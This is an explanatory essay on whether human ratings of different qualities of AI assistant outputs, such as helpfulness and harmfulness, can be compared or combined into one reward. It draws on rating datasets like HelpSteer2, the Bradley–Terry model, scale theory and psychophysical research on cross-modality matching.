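# Can human ratings of different qualities of AI outputs be compared with one another?

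## What raters are asked to score, and what comparing two attributes could mean

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on human judgments. Raters read an assistant's output, the text it produces, and either score it or pick the better of two outputs. On many rating forms, raters give each output a separate score for each attribute, meaning a quality the developers care about, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmfulness. The developers usually then combine these scores into one, because common training methods work by increasing a single number.

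A merged score adds points for helpfulness to points for harmlessness. Whether that makes sense is a question about measurement that is older than AI. Psychologists who study perception have long asked whether a person can say that a light is brighter than a sound is loud. Economists have argued over whether one person's gain can be larger than another's loss.

The best-known list of attributes comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at any task that isn't harmful. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses confidence that matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory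 text and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues called these criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between them.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the list of "helpful, honest and harmless" as one of the most prominent and influential frameworks of its kind. An automated grader in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) still sorts an assistant's stated goals by whether they fit those three words. But the words overlap even as defined. The definition of helpfulness contains an exception for harm, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says a chatbot's honesty is valuable largely because it contributes to helpfulness and makes serious harms less likely.

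### A rating form

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 raters in the United States to build *HelpSteer2*, a public collection of ratings from the chip company NVIDIA. Each rater read a prompt (what the user had typed) and then scored two outputs, one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each output. The collection has 21,362 outputs, two for each of 10,681 prompts.

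| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless; misses what the user wanted | Extremely helpful; fits the spirit of the prompt |
| Correctness | Everything is false, or the output tackles the wrong task | Fully accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear, with no contradictions |
| Complexity | Language that a child can follow | The professional language of an expert |
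| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Particularly long or wordy for that prompt |

Each point between the ends of the scale has its own description. For correctness, a 3 means mostly accurate with a little missing and nothing misleading, a 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, and a 1 means mostly wrong or incomplete. Raters also mark each output as either safe or unsafe, so an output with one swear word gets the same "unsafe" mark as one that promotes a crime.

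In one example from the raters' guidelines, a prompt asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema. The output describes eczema as a possible sign of a tainted body and soul, and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It scores 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, and it fails on safety. Each score is easy to defend by itself, but it is much less clear how the 3 for coherence relates to the 0 for correctness. Complexity and verbosity are even harder to compare with correctness, because a higher score on either describes the output without making it better or worse.

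Other developers divide quality into different attributes. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 instead of people to score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5. On instruction-following, a 1 is labelled "Irrelevant", a 4 "Almost There" and a 5 "Comprehensive Compliance". For one of their models, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores.

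Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on raters' choices instead of scores. The raters chatted with a model and saw two possible outputs at every turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest output. In another they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful output. The raters mostly decided for themselves what these words meant. Neither task required them to state how much help would offset how much harm, even though helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A model trained mainly to predict choices about one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

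### From judgments to a reward

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score outputs. Developers use it to train the assistant to produce outputs that earn higher scores. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model condenses the prompt and output into a single long list of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score, called the reward.

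Developers can train a model to directly predict the scores from a form like HelpSteer2's. Wang and colleagues had their model output one number for each of the five attributes, and trained it to minimize the squared difference between each prediction and the raters' score. They still had to combine the predictions into a single reward, so they gave a weight to each attribute they used.

With choices between two outputs, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r for the score of an output. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

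$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Bai and colleagues checked the formula on choices held back from training. The gaps predicted those choices very well for a model trained on helpfulness alone, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harm was slightly under-confident. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on this kind of training, that almost everyone in practice trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

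The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two outputs' scores. As Wang and colleagues point out, a developer could add any number to the scores of all outputs for one prompt, and a different number for the next prompt, without changing any predicted choice, so an output that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. The size of the gap measures how predictable the choice is. Suppose a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to choices about harm and another to choices about help. In both, a gap of 1 means that raters have a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring output. The two choices are equally predictable, but the differences in harm and help may not be equally large, because raters may agree almost perfectly about a trivial difference if it is easy to spot.

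Pairwise choices can also hide the attributes. Huo and colleagues give the example of a prompt about mitochondria, where a reward model scored a short, accurate output at 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one at −0.92. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a probability of about 90% that the short output is preferred. Nobody can tell from the two scores whether accuracy or brevity earned the higher one. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the attributes that a reward model combines into a single score. Some comparison between attributes still took place, in the rater's judgment or the model's training, but no one recorded it.

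### Three questions in one

The question of whether helpfulness can be compared with harmfulness may mean any of three things. All three concern an attribute's intensity or what that intensity is worth. Intensity is how strongly the attribute is present in an output, as the rater perceives it.

- **Level comparability:** it makes sense to say that an output is more harmful than it is helpful.
- **Unit comparability:** it makes sense to say that a difference in harmfulness is larger than a difference in helpfulness, for instance that an edit removed more harm than help.
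- **Exchange rate:** how much of one attribute is worth giving up for a given gain in another.

The distinction between levels and units comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's interests into one decision and so makes comparisons between persons. Roberts (2006) treats the comparability of levels and the comparability of differences as separate assumptions, which have different consequences for how one may combine people's welfare. Hedden and Nebel (2024) extend the framework to concepts with several dimensions by treating each dimension like a person with a ranking of the options. They note that it is plausible that everybody's welfare sits on the same type of scale, but much less plausible that all dimensions do. HelpSteer2, for example, has four grades of unhelpfulness below the top score but only one grade of danger.

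Even in ordinary cases, a rater may be able to compare two attributes in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose a user wants to clear a blocked drain, and the output gives a passable tip about a plunger and then recommends pouring bleach and an acid cleaner down together, which releases a poisonous gas. A rater may find it obvious that this output is more harmful than it is helpful, which is a comparison of levels. She may still lack an exchange rate between the two, either because she doesn't know how good the rest of the advice would have to be to make up for the gas, or because she thinks no amount of plumbing advice would be enough.

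Conversely, people can have an exchange rate between two attributes even when comparing their levels seems to make no sense. Tenants choose between cheap flats and short commutes, and from enough of those choices an economist can estimate how many minutes of travel a hundred pounds of rent is worth to them. No tenant needs to believe that a flat is more cheap than its commute is short.

Comparable units without comparable levels are less familiar. Suppose two hikers carry altimeters that read in metres, but neither set the instrument to a known height before leaving. In the evening they can tell who climbed further that day but not who is sleeping higher up. Similarly, a rater could be confident that an edit removed more harm than help but unable to say whether the edited output is more helpful than harmful. Her confidence also wouldn't settle whether the edit was a good idea, because she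 may care far more about the smaller loss of help than about the larger reduction in harm.

A rater can also compare the levels of two attributes without units, by sorting both into "slight", "moderate" and "strong" with no finer distinctions. Strong harm then exceeds slight help, but the distance from slight to moderate has no particular size.

Average scores depend on the wording of the rating form, so they don't by themselves show that outputs have more of one quality than another. In HelpSteer2, outputs averaged 3.64 for coherence and 2.87 for helpfulness. If NVIDIA had reserved the top coherence score for prose that a professional editor would leave untouched, the coherence average would probably have been lower, even though the outputs were just as clear.

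### What the numbers can bear

A conclusion about lengths should hold whether they are measured in inches or centimetres, since both units are equally legitimate. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes how the psychologist S. S. Stevens based a classification of scales on this idea. Each type of scale has its own permitted changes, which alter the numbers but preserve everything they legitimately express. Three of the types matter here.

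On an ordinal scale, the numbers indicate only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is permitted. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives one of Stevens's own examples, the hardness of minerals. A mineral of hardness 4 is harder than one of hardness 3, and labelling them 40 and 7 would work equally well.

Differences on an interval scale are meaningful, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant gives an equally valid scale. For example, multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

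A ratio scale has a true zero, and its units can be changed only by multiplying every value by a positive constant, so an object that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Stevens also put perceived loudness, measured in sones, on a ratio scale, in effect claiming that people can hear when one sound is twice as loud as another.

Ratings from 0 to 4 fall somewhere near the bottom of this ladder. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 scores ordinal, but they measured agreement between raters with a statistic that weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, and they trained their reward model on squared errors. Both procedures treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, so they use the scores as an interval scale. The scale is also coarse. In a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters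 scored both outputs and then stated which they preferred and by how much. The stated preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs where both outputs had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them. Some of those preferences may rest on other attributes, such as length, but others probably reflect real differences in helpfulness that are too small for a five-point scale.

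Even if helpfulness and harmlessness are both measured on interval scales, which is a generous assumption, each has its own arbitrary unit and zero. A developer may therefore multiply one attribute's scores by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the other's. Unit comparability requires any multiplication to apply to both attributes at once, as it would if the two hikers switched from metres to feet together. Level comparability also requires a shared zero.

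Without a shared unit, rescaling one attribute can change which output has the higher total score. Suppose raters score two outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 0 to 4, with higher scores better. Output A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and output B scores 2 and 3. The sums are 6 and 5, so A wins. If we multiply all harmlessness scores by 3, which an interval scale permits, the sums become 10 and 11, and B wins even though the raters' judgments haven't changed. The outputs tie at 8 when the multiplier is 2, and B wins with any larger multiplier.

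Adding a constant to one attribute, however, does not change the ranking. If every output gets 3 extra points for helpfulness, the sums are 9 and 8, and A still leads by one. Ranking outputs by the sum of their scores therefore requires the attributes to have matching units, but not matching zero points. Other ways of combining the scores have different requirements, as the same two outputs show.

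| Way of combining | Original scores (A, B) | Harmlessness times 3 (A, B) | Helpfulness plus 3 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | 6, 5: A wins | 10, 11: B wins | 9, 8: A wins |
| Multiply the two scores | 8, 6: A wins | 24, 18: A wins | 14, 15: B wins |
| Take the lower score | 2, 2: tie | 4, 2: A wins | 2, 3: B wins |

Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units but requires a true zero for each attribute. Judging an output by its weaker attribute compares levels directly, so changing either attribute's unit or zero point can change the ranking. If the scores are only ordinal, any relabeling that keeps their order is equally valid, and relabeling can change which output has the higher sum. For example, relabeling the harmlessness points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as 0, 1, 2, 5, 9 puts B ahead of A, 7 to 6.

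The multiplier comes up in practice. Huo and colleagues built their tests from existing datasets in which raters had scored harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 0 to 4. Stretching the harm scale to the length of the helpfulness scale means multiplying harm scores by four thirds, and leaving it alone is also a choice. Whoever chooses the number of points on each scale therefore partly determines how much each attribute counts.

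Adding scores with an exchange rate between the attributes handles changes of scale better than simply summing them. Suppose one point of harmlessness is worth one point of helpfulness on the original form. If someone triples the harmlessness scores, they can restore the original ranking by cutting the weight on those scores to a third. The units of the two scales don't matter as long as the weights are adjusted to match, but the exchange rate has to come from something other than the scores.

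There are three main views of what could make scores on different attributes comparable. The first is that people perceive the strength of every attribute on one shared scale of intensity, so a rater can compare harm with help as directly as one weight with another. The second is that a rater knows only how an output ranks among others on each attribute separately, so "more harmful than helpful" means that it ranks higher for harm than for help. The third is that attributes become comparable only through people's choices about how much of one to give up for more of another.

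## The view that raters use one scale of intensity for every attribute

The case for a single scale starts with the finding that people can match intensities across different senses fairly easily. Asked to turn up a sound until it is as loud as a lamp is bright, they will settle on a volume. *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024) describes an experiment from almost a century ago in which Erich von Hornbostel had three people match musical pitches and scents to shades of grey. He remarked that anyone can find the piano note that sounds as bright as lilac smells, although people generally think the task is nonsense until they are persuaded to try it. The matches were consistent with one another, and von Hornbostel concluded that all the senses share a dimension of brightness.

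S. S. Stevens quantified a similar idea about intensity. If he was right, and if the scale extends beyond the senses, a rater uses the same internal scale to score how helpful an output is and how harmful it is.

### The power law

In magnitude estimation, people give numbers in proportion to perceived intensity. Someone who calls the first sound 10 should call a sound that seems twice as loud 20. From data of this kind Stevens concluded that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. Doubling the energy of a light, for instance, multiplies its brightness by the same factor whether the light is dim or dazzling. That makes perceived intensity a power function of physical strength:

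$$\psi = k\,x^{a}$$

Here x is the physical strength of the stimulus, ψ is its perceived intensity, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the attribute. Published exponents differ a great deal:

| Attribute | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (a small disc of light in the dark) | 0.33 | 1.3 times as bright |
| Loudness (sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.6 times as loud |
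| Length of a line | 1 | Twice as long |
| Muscle force | 1.7 | 3.2 times as forceful |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | 11 times as strong |

Stevens argued in *Psychophysics* (1975) that steady ratios are useful because they let us understand speech at different volumes and recognize a picture when a cloud dims the sun.

The exponents may reflect how people use numbers as much as what they perceive. Someone who is reluctant to use large numbers will produce a low exponent for everything. Cross-modality matching avoids this problem by having people adjust one stimulus until it seems as intense as another, instead of assigning numbers.

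### What a match should look like

Suppose the perceived brightness of a light of strength x is k·x^a, and the perceived loudness of a sound of strength y is m·y^b. If both intensities lie on one scale, a match is a pair of stimuli for which they are equal:

$$k\,x^{a} = m\,y^{b}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for y gives

$$\log y = \frac{a}{b}\,\log x + \frac{\log k - \log m}{b}$$

The matches should therefore fall on a straight line with slope a/b on a graph with logarithmic axes. The predicted slope does not depend on a person's habits with numbers, because someone who compresses all her numbers lowers a and b in the same proportion, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

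For brightness and loudness, the exponent for sound pressure must first be converted to one for sound energy, because experimenters plot both stimuli in decibels, where 10 decibels means ten times the energy. Sound energy rises with the square of sound pressure, so an exponent of 0.67 for pressure is about 0.33 for energy. The predicted slope is then 0.33 divided by 0.33, or 1, so people should add 10 decibels to the sound for each 10 decibels added to the light. Other experiments give slightly different exponents. Stevens and Greenbaum's *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* cites 0.6 for sound pressure when people listen with both ears, which raises the predicted slope to 1.1.

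The classic test is *Cross-modality matching of brightness and loudness* (J. C. Stevens and Marks, 1965). Ten people adjusted a noise until it seemed as loud as a patch of light was bright, for eight lights spread over 50 decibels. In another session, they adjusted the light to match noises set by the experimenter. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* (Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum, 2021) describes this as one of relatively few direct tests of the predicted slope and reports that the prediction held. It reports the same for studies that matched loudness to the length of a line, and pain to the strength of a handgrip.

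Handgrip makes a more dramatic test because the exponents are so far apart. Stevens, Mack and Stevens (1960), in *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip*, had people squeeze a device to match how intense a stimulus felt. With the exponents in the table, doubling an electric current should roughly quadruple the force of the squeeze (the slope is 3.5/1.7, about 2), while doubling the energy of a light should raise it by only about 14%. The researchers used current, light, noise, a tone and vibration, and reported that the separately measured scales predicted the form of all five matching functions.

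The agreement is looser than this suggests. People tend to shorten the range of whatever they control. When they adjust the sound, they make faint sounds too loud and loud ones too faint, so the line is too shallow. When they adjust the light, the same tendency makes the line too steep. One pair of attributes therefore yields two slopes, and the prediction has to fall somewhere between them. Stevens and Greenbaum called this the regression effect and found it in all kinds of matches, including those between numbers and durations. For the duration of a noise, the exponent was 0.87 when people gave the numbers and 1.20 when they produced the durations. Naumann repeated the 1965 experiment in *Cross-modal matching of brightness and loudness and internal references* and also found two slopes.

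Some derived slopes miss the prediction by a wide margin. Ward (1990), in *Mixed-method mixed-modality psychophysical scaling*, had people judge lights and tones in the same series, partly with numbers and partly by tapping out a duration on a key. He then worked out which tone would have earned the same judgment as each light. The results were nearly straight lines, but with slopes of 1.4 to 1.6. These slopes may still fit the power law, because his lights were small dots, and published exponents for the brightness of a point of light run as high as 0.5, which would predict a slope of about 1.5. But they may instead reflect the ranges he used, since his tones covered 45 decibels and his lights only 27. Anyone who matched the faintest tone to the dimmest light and the loudest to the brightest would have produced a slope of 45/27, or about 1.7. Exponents also vary by a factor of two or more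 between individuals, and tend to rise when the range of stimuli shrinks. Because the exponents used to make the prediction vary so much, a matching slope near the predicted value is decent evidence, but not as precise a confirmation as the algebra might suggest.

The slope tests how quickly each intensity grows, but even a perfect slope can't show whether a given light really is as intense as a given sound, which matters for ratings. The constants k and m affect only the height of the line, so someone for whom every light seemed ten times as intense would produce a line with the same slope as everyone else's, only higher or lower.

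### Three senses on one scale

Testing the height of the line requires a third attribute. Nordin (1994), in *Context effects, reliability, and internal consistency of intermodal joint scaling*, had 12 people judge the smell of pyridine (a pungent chemical), the loudness of a noise and the brightness of a light. They judged nine strengths of each, eight times per strength under each condition. In some sessions they judged odours alone. In others, two senses alternated: odour and sound, odour and light, or sound and light. Nordin told them to use the same scale in all 14 sessions. They were to give an odour and a sound of equal intensity the same number, and an odour twice as intense as a sound twice the sound's number.

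With three pairings, the results from any two can be used to predict the third. If a person's numbers imply that a certain odour is as intense as a certain light, and that this light is as intense as a 53-decibel noise, then the odour should match the noise when those two alternate. Nordin checked both the slope and the height of each line, and the predicted values were close to the measured ones for 11 of the 12 people and for the group average. People's judgments of odour varied about as much from one repetition to the next when they switched between senses as when they judged odour alone.

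This is the best evidence so far that raters judge actual levels of intensity. But odour ratings also depended on what else people were judging. All 12 people gave odours higher numbers on average when odours alternated with sounds or lights than when they judged odours alone, even though the instructions told them to use one scale throughout. For most of them, the numbers also rose less steeply with concentration. Odours scored higher alongside lights than alongside sounds, while loudness and brightness ratings showed no significant change when the stimulus they were paired with changed. Nordin suggested that ratings of the odours, which were slightly weaker overall, shifted towards the preceding sound or light, and that smells may be easier to influence because they are less distinct than sights and sounds. If that is right, it is a problem for rating forms, since helpfulness is surely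 no more distinct than a smell.

The design could also explain the consistency. Before the experiment, eight other people chose sounds and lights to match the weakest and strongest odours, so the three ranges of intensity were roughly equal. Someone who judged only whether each stimulus was weak, middling or strong for its kind would have been about as consistent.

The instructions may also have created the shared scale. Bonn and Cantlon (2017), in *Spontaneous, modality-general abstraction of a ratio scale*, asked people to rate how similar two short sequences were, without telling them what pattern to look for. In some trials one sequence consisted of squares of different sizes and the other of noises of different loudness. People rated sequences as more similar when the ratios between neighbouring items matched than when only the order matched. So people carry fairly exact information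 about magnitude from one sense to another without being asked to. But that information is a ratio, and two sequences can share the ratio 1 to 2 even if the squares don't seem as big as the noises seem loud.

### Attributes with no physical measure

Harmfulness is more like the seriousness of a crime than like brightness, and researchers have tried to put seriousness on a scale too. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang, in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), had students, police officers and juvenile court judges score descriptions of offences. S. S. Stevens treated their results as an extension of psychophysics in *A Metric for the Social Consensus* (1966). Theft has a physical measure, the sum stolen, and its judged seriousness grew as a power of that sum with an exponent of about 0.17. At that rate, a thief would have to take nearly 60 times as much money for the crime to seem twice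 as serious.

Most offences and nearly all opinions have no such measure. The political scientist Milton Lodge described a way round this in his manual *Magnitude Scaling* (1981). People rate each item twice, first by giving a number in proportion to the strength of their opinion and then by drawing a line in proportion to it. The exponent for line length is about 1, so a plot of the numbers against the lines on logarithmic axes should have a slope of 1. If people favoured round numbers or were reluctant to go above 100, their lines would probably not show the same distortion, and the slope would differ from 1.

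The right slope shows that people expressed one judgment consistently in two ways, but not that a judgment on one attribute is comparable with a judgment on another. Suppose a rater judges three outputs for helpfulness, giving numbers of 10, 20 and 40 and lines of 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. For harmfulness, she gives the same outputs numbers of 3, 6 and 12 and lines of 1.5, 3 and 6 centimetres. Both attributes pass the check with a slope of exactly 1. If she tripled everything she gave for harmfulness, the numbers would be 9, 18 and 36, the lines would be 4.5, 9 and 18 centimetres, and the slope would still be 1. But her highest harmfulness score, which was less than a third of her highest helpfulness score, would now nearly equal it. The check can't detect this change because it only compares numbers with lines within each attribute.

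### Intensity matching and the mock juries

Daniel Kahneman gave the broadest version of the one-scale view in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He thought people constantly and effortlessly match intensities across attributes, even attributes far removed from the senses, and he called this ability intensity matching. For example, people who are told that a girl named Julie read fluently at four can say how tall a man would have to be to match her precocity. Kahneman also described experiments in which some people adjusted the loudness of a sound to match the severity of crimes, and others did the same for punishments. He suggested that if you heard a soft note for a crime and a much louder one for its punishment, you would feel that an injustice had been done.

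Matching punishments to crimes is close to what a rater would do in comparing harm with help, since no instrument measures the severity of a crime or a punishment. But the sense of injustice could also come from people's views about which sentence each crime deserves. They could hold those views without feeling that the crime and the sentence are equally intense.

Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein tested how well people agree on such judgments in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). They gave nearly 900 jury-eligible Texans cases in which a company's product had injured someone. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and another rated how severely to punish it. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. People of different sexes, incomes and education levels agreed fairly well about outrage and punishment, but the dollar awards for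 a single case varied enormously.

Their explanation came from psychophysics. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody had told the mock jurors what sum counts as moderate. Each juror therefore had to pick a reference point, as people do in magnitude estimation when the experimenter sets no standard. Two jurors could feel the same indignation and want equally severe punishment, yet one might award $100,000 and the other $10 million.

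This gives the single-scale view some support, because the disagreement seems to arise when people translate a widely shared feeling into dollars. It also favours forms like HelpSteer2's, whose scales have a fixed top and bottom. But agreement about which cases rate a 5 for outrage, and which rate a 5 for punishment, doesn't make the two 5s equal, because the researchers set the ends of both 0-to-6 scales. Worse injuries raised the punishment people wanted but had little effect on their outrage, so the two ratings didn't even follow the same facts.

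### From lights to outputs

The defender argues that people match intensities across the senses in an orderly way, roughly as their separate scales predict. They can also put three senses on one scale and stay consistent, and they do something similar with crimes and punishments. The defender concludes that a rater who reads an output about blocked drains perceives its helpfulness and harmfulness on the same internal scale. On this view, if she is instructed on the form to use one set of numbers for both, a 3 for harm and a 3 for help mean the same strength, so she could compare both levels and differences.

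The inference requires a rating form that tells raters to give equal numbers to equal intensities, as Nordin told people to do across senses. Few developers use such a form. HelpSteer2's form, for example, words every point separately for each attribute. Equal intensity also doesn't establish equal value, since a lamp can be as bright as a trumpet is loud without the two being worth the same. And as Spence and Di Stefano point out about the senses, orderly matching is consistent with a shared dimension but does not entail one.

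The argument is weakest where it moves from light and sound to AI outputs, because helpfulness cannot be measured with an instrument or varied by itself. For light and sound, experimenters measured the stimuli with instruments and used the exponents from one task to predict the result of another, and the prediction could have failed. No instrument measures how much help an output contains, so there is no x from which to estimate an exponent for helpfulness, and without an exponent there is no predicted slope. Researchers also cannot make an output more helpful while keeping everything else the same, since extra steps make it longer and sometimes more dangerous. Harm is occasionally easier to vary, as when a researcher changes the dose of a poison or the sum lost to a fraud.

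A version of Nordin's consistency test would work without a dial. Researchers could look for an output A that raters find as helpful as output B is harmful, and an output C that they find as clear as B is harmful. They could then ask the raters whether A is as helpful as C is clear. Raters who use one scale of intensity should say yes, but so should raters who have no such scale and merely match the top of one attribute to the top of the next.

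## The view that raters compare only standings within each attribute

Raters who match the top of one attribute to the top of the next may be doing what everyone does. Some psychologists hold that a rater compares an output with other outputs in harm, separately compares it with others in help, and then compares the two results. On this view, nobody compares harm and help on a single scale. The psychologists disagree about whether the comparisons within each attribute are ratios, such as "twice as harmful as the last one", or places in a set, such as "among the worst of this batch".

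### Matching ratios to ratios

The version with ratios is called relation theory. It holds that people perceive, for example, that one light is three times as bright as another and look for a sound that is three times as loud as another, so a light by itself has no matching sound. Ellermeier and colleagues trace the theory to the first formal work on cross-modality matching, which contrasted it with "mapping theory", the idea that people match a single light to a single sound because the two seem equally intense. David Krantz developed the formal theory in *A theory of magnitude estimation and cross-modality matching* (1972), and Roger Shepard argued for the relational reading in 1978.

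Keep the earlier formulas, k·x^a for brightness and m·y^b for loudness, and let x₀ and y₀ be a reference light and a reference sound, perhaps the first pair in the session. A match now requires equal ratios:

$$\frac{k\,x^{a}}{k\,x_0^{a}} = \frac{m\,y^{b}}{m\,y_0^{b}}$$

The constants k and m cancel. Taking logarithms and solving for y gives

$$\log y = \frac{a}{b}\,\log x + \left(\log y_0 - \frac{a}{b}\,\log x_0\right)$$

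The slope is a/b, as it is if people use one shared scale. Only the term in brackets, which sets the height of the line, is different. On a shared scale the height depends on k and m, whereas in relation theory it depends on which light and sound a person uses as references.

For brightness and loudness, the predicted slope is about 1. Someone whose references are a 60-decibel light and a 50-decibel noise will match a 70-decibel light to a 60-decibel noise. Someone who pairs the same reference light with a 70-decibel noise will match the 70-decibel light to an 80-decibel noise. The two people's matches fall on lines 20 decibels apart, but both lines have the predicted slope. All the experiments that confirmed slopes therefore support relation theory just as well as they support a shared scale.

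Relation theory can also account for Nordin's consistent results with smells, noises and lights, as long as each person kept the same reference smell, noise and light throughout. A smell at twice its reference would then match a noise at twice its reference, that noise would match a light at twice its reference, and the three pairings would agree. The theories predict different results only when the references change. On a shared scale, a light should match the same sound whatever else the person has seen, whereas in relation theory a new reference moves the whole line of matches up or down.

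Relation theory allows a rater to make some comparisons between attributes but not others. Suppose she may use numbers of any size, and she gives the first output 10 for helpfulness and 10 for harmfulness because 10 is a comfortable place to start. The second output seems twice as helpful and three times as harmful, so she gives it 20 and 30. If she had started with 20 for helpfulness and still 10 for harmfulness, she would have given it 40 and 30. Whether the second output looks more harmful than helpful depends on her starting numbers, but harmfulness grew by the larger factor either way. Like the hikers with unset altimeters, she can compare changes but not levels. This is a kind of unit comparability, but the units are ratios, such as doublings and triplings, and a point on a form from 0 to 4 isn't a ratio.

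Raters may not even distinguish ratios from differences. *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) discusses a 1954 experiment in which W. R. Garner had 18 people set the loudness of a sound between two others. In one task they tried to make the two differences in loudness equal, and in the other they tried to make the two ratios equal. With outer sounds of loudness 2 and 8, the answers should be 5 and 4. Yet 13 of the 18 chose the same sound both times. Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, which a theorist may write as either a ratio or a distance. If he was right, "harm doubled" and "harm went up a step" can describe the same perception. Neither description lets the rater compare levels, because the size of a step doesn't show where it started.

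Global psychophysics, a later theory that Naumann tested, combines references with a shared scale. In this theory, people judge the light and the sound against reference intensities that they generate themselves, and all of these intensities lie on one psychological scale. The references depend on whether a stimulus is the fixed standard or the one the person adjusts. If the theory is correct, a rater could have a single scale for harm and help and still give different answers depending on which she considered first.

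### Matching places in a set

A huge mouse is big for a mouse and a newborn elephant is small for an elephant, but the elephant is still bigger. People can compare their sizes directly, ignoring species. It is much harder to say whether the mouse is more big than the elephant is clever. The only way may be to compare where the mouse ranks among mice for size with where the elephant ranks among elephants for cleverness.

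In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) built a theory of psychological relativity around this difference. Other items may change the values that a person compares, or only the number she reports afterward. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that when people compare two items on one attribute, the other items affect only the report. When people compare items on different attributes, as their judges did with the darkness of dot patterns and the size of circles, the other items change the compared values themselves. In that case, people first find each item's place in its own set and then compare the places.

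Whether ratings can be corrected afterwards depends on whether the context distorts only the report or changes the values themselves. A distorted report can still preserve the order of what the person perceived, so a researcher may be able to undo the distortion. But if the context changes the values, the order can change too, and an output that was more harmful than helpful in one batch may be more helpful than harmful in the next.

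### How people place an item in a set

Psychological relativity needs a rule for working out an item's place, and it takes one from the range-frequency theory that Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. Parducci thought that people compromise between two tendencies. They divide the distance from the lowest item to the highest into equal parts, and they also try to use each point of the rating scale equally often. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, write the compromise as a weighted average:

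$$J = w\,\frac{r-1}{n-1} + (1-w)\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Here s is the item's perceived value, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest values in the set. r is the item's rank, counting from 1 at the bottom, and n is the number of items. Both fractions and the judgment J run from 0 to 1. The weight w on rank is typically about 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predicted rating is 4J.

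Suppose a rater sees an output with a perceived harm of 5 in one of two batches of six outputs. In the mild batch, the harm values are 0, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. In the severe batch, they are 0, 5, 8, 9, 9 and 10. The output's helpfulness rating is 2.0 in both batches.

| | Mild batch | Severe batch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the range | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Position by rank | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
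| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Harm rating, 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Compared with helpfulness of 2.0 | More harmful than helpful | More helpful than harmful |

The verdict reverses even though the output and its perceived harm are the same in both batches. A developer who subtracts the harm rating from the help rating would get −0.6 for the output in the mild batch and +0.6 in the severe one. The differences between harm ratings also change. The worst output in each batch has a harm of 10 and is rated 4, which is 1.4 points above this output's rating in the mild batch and 2.6 points above it in the severe one.

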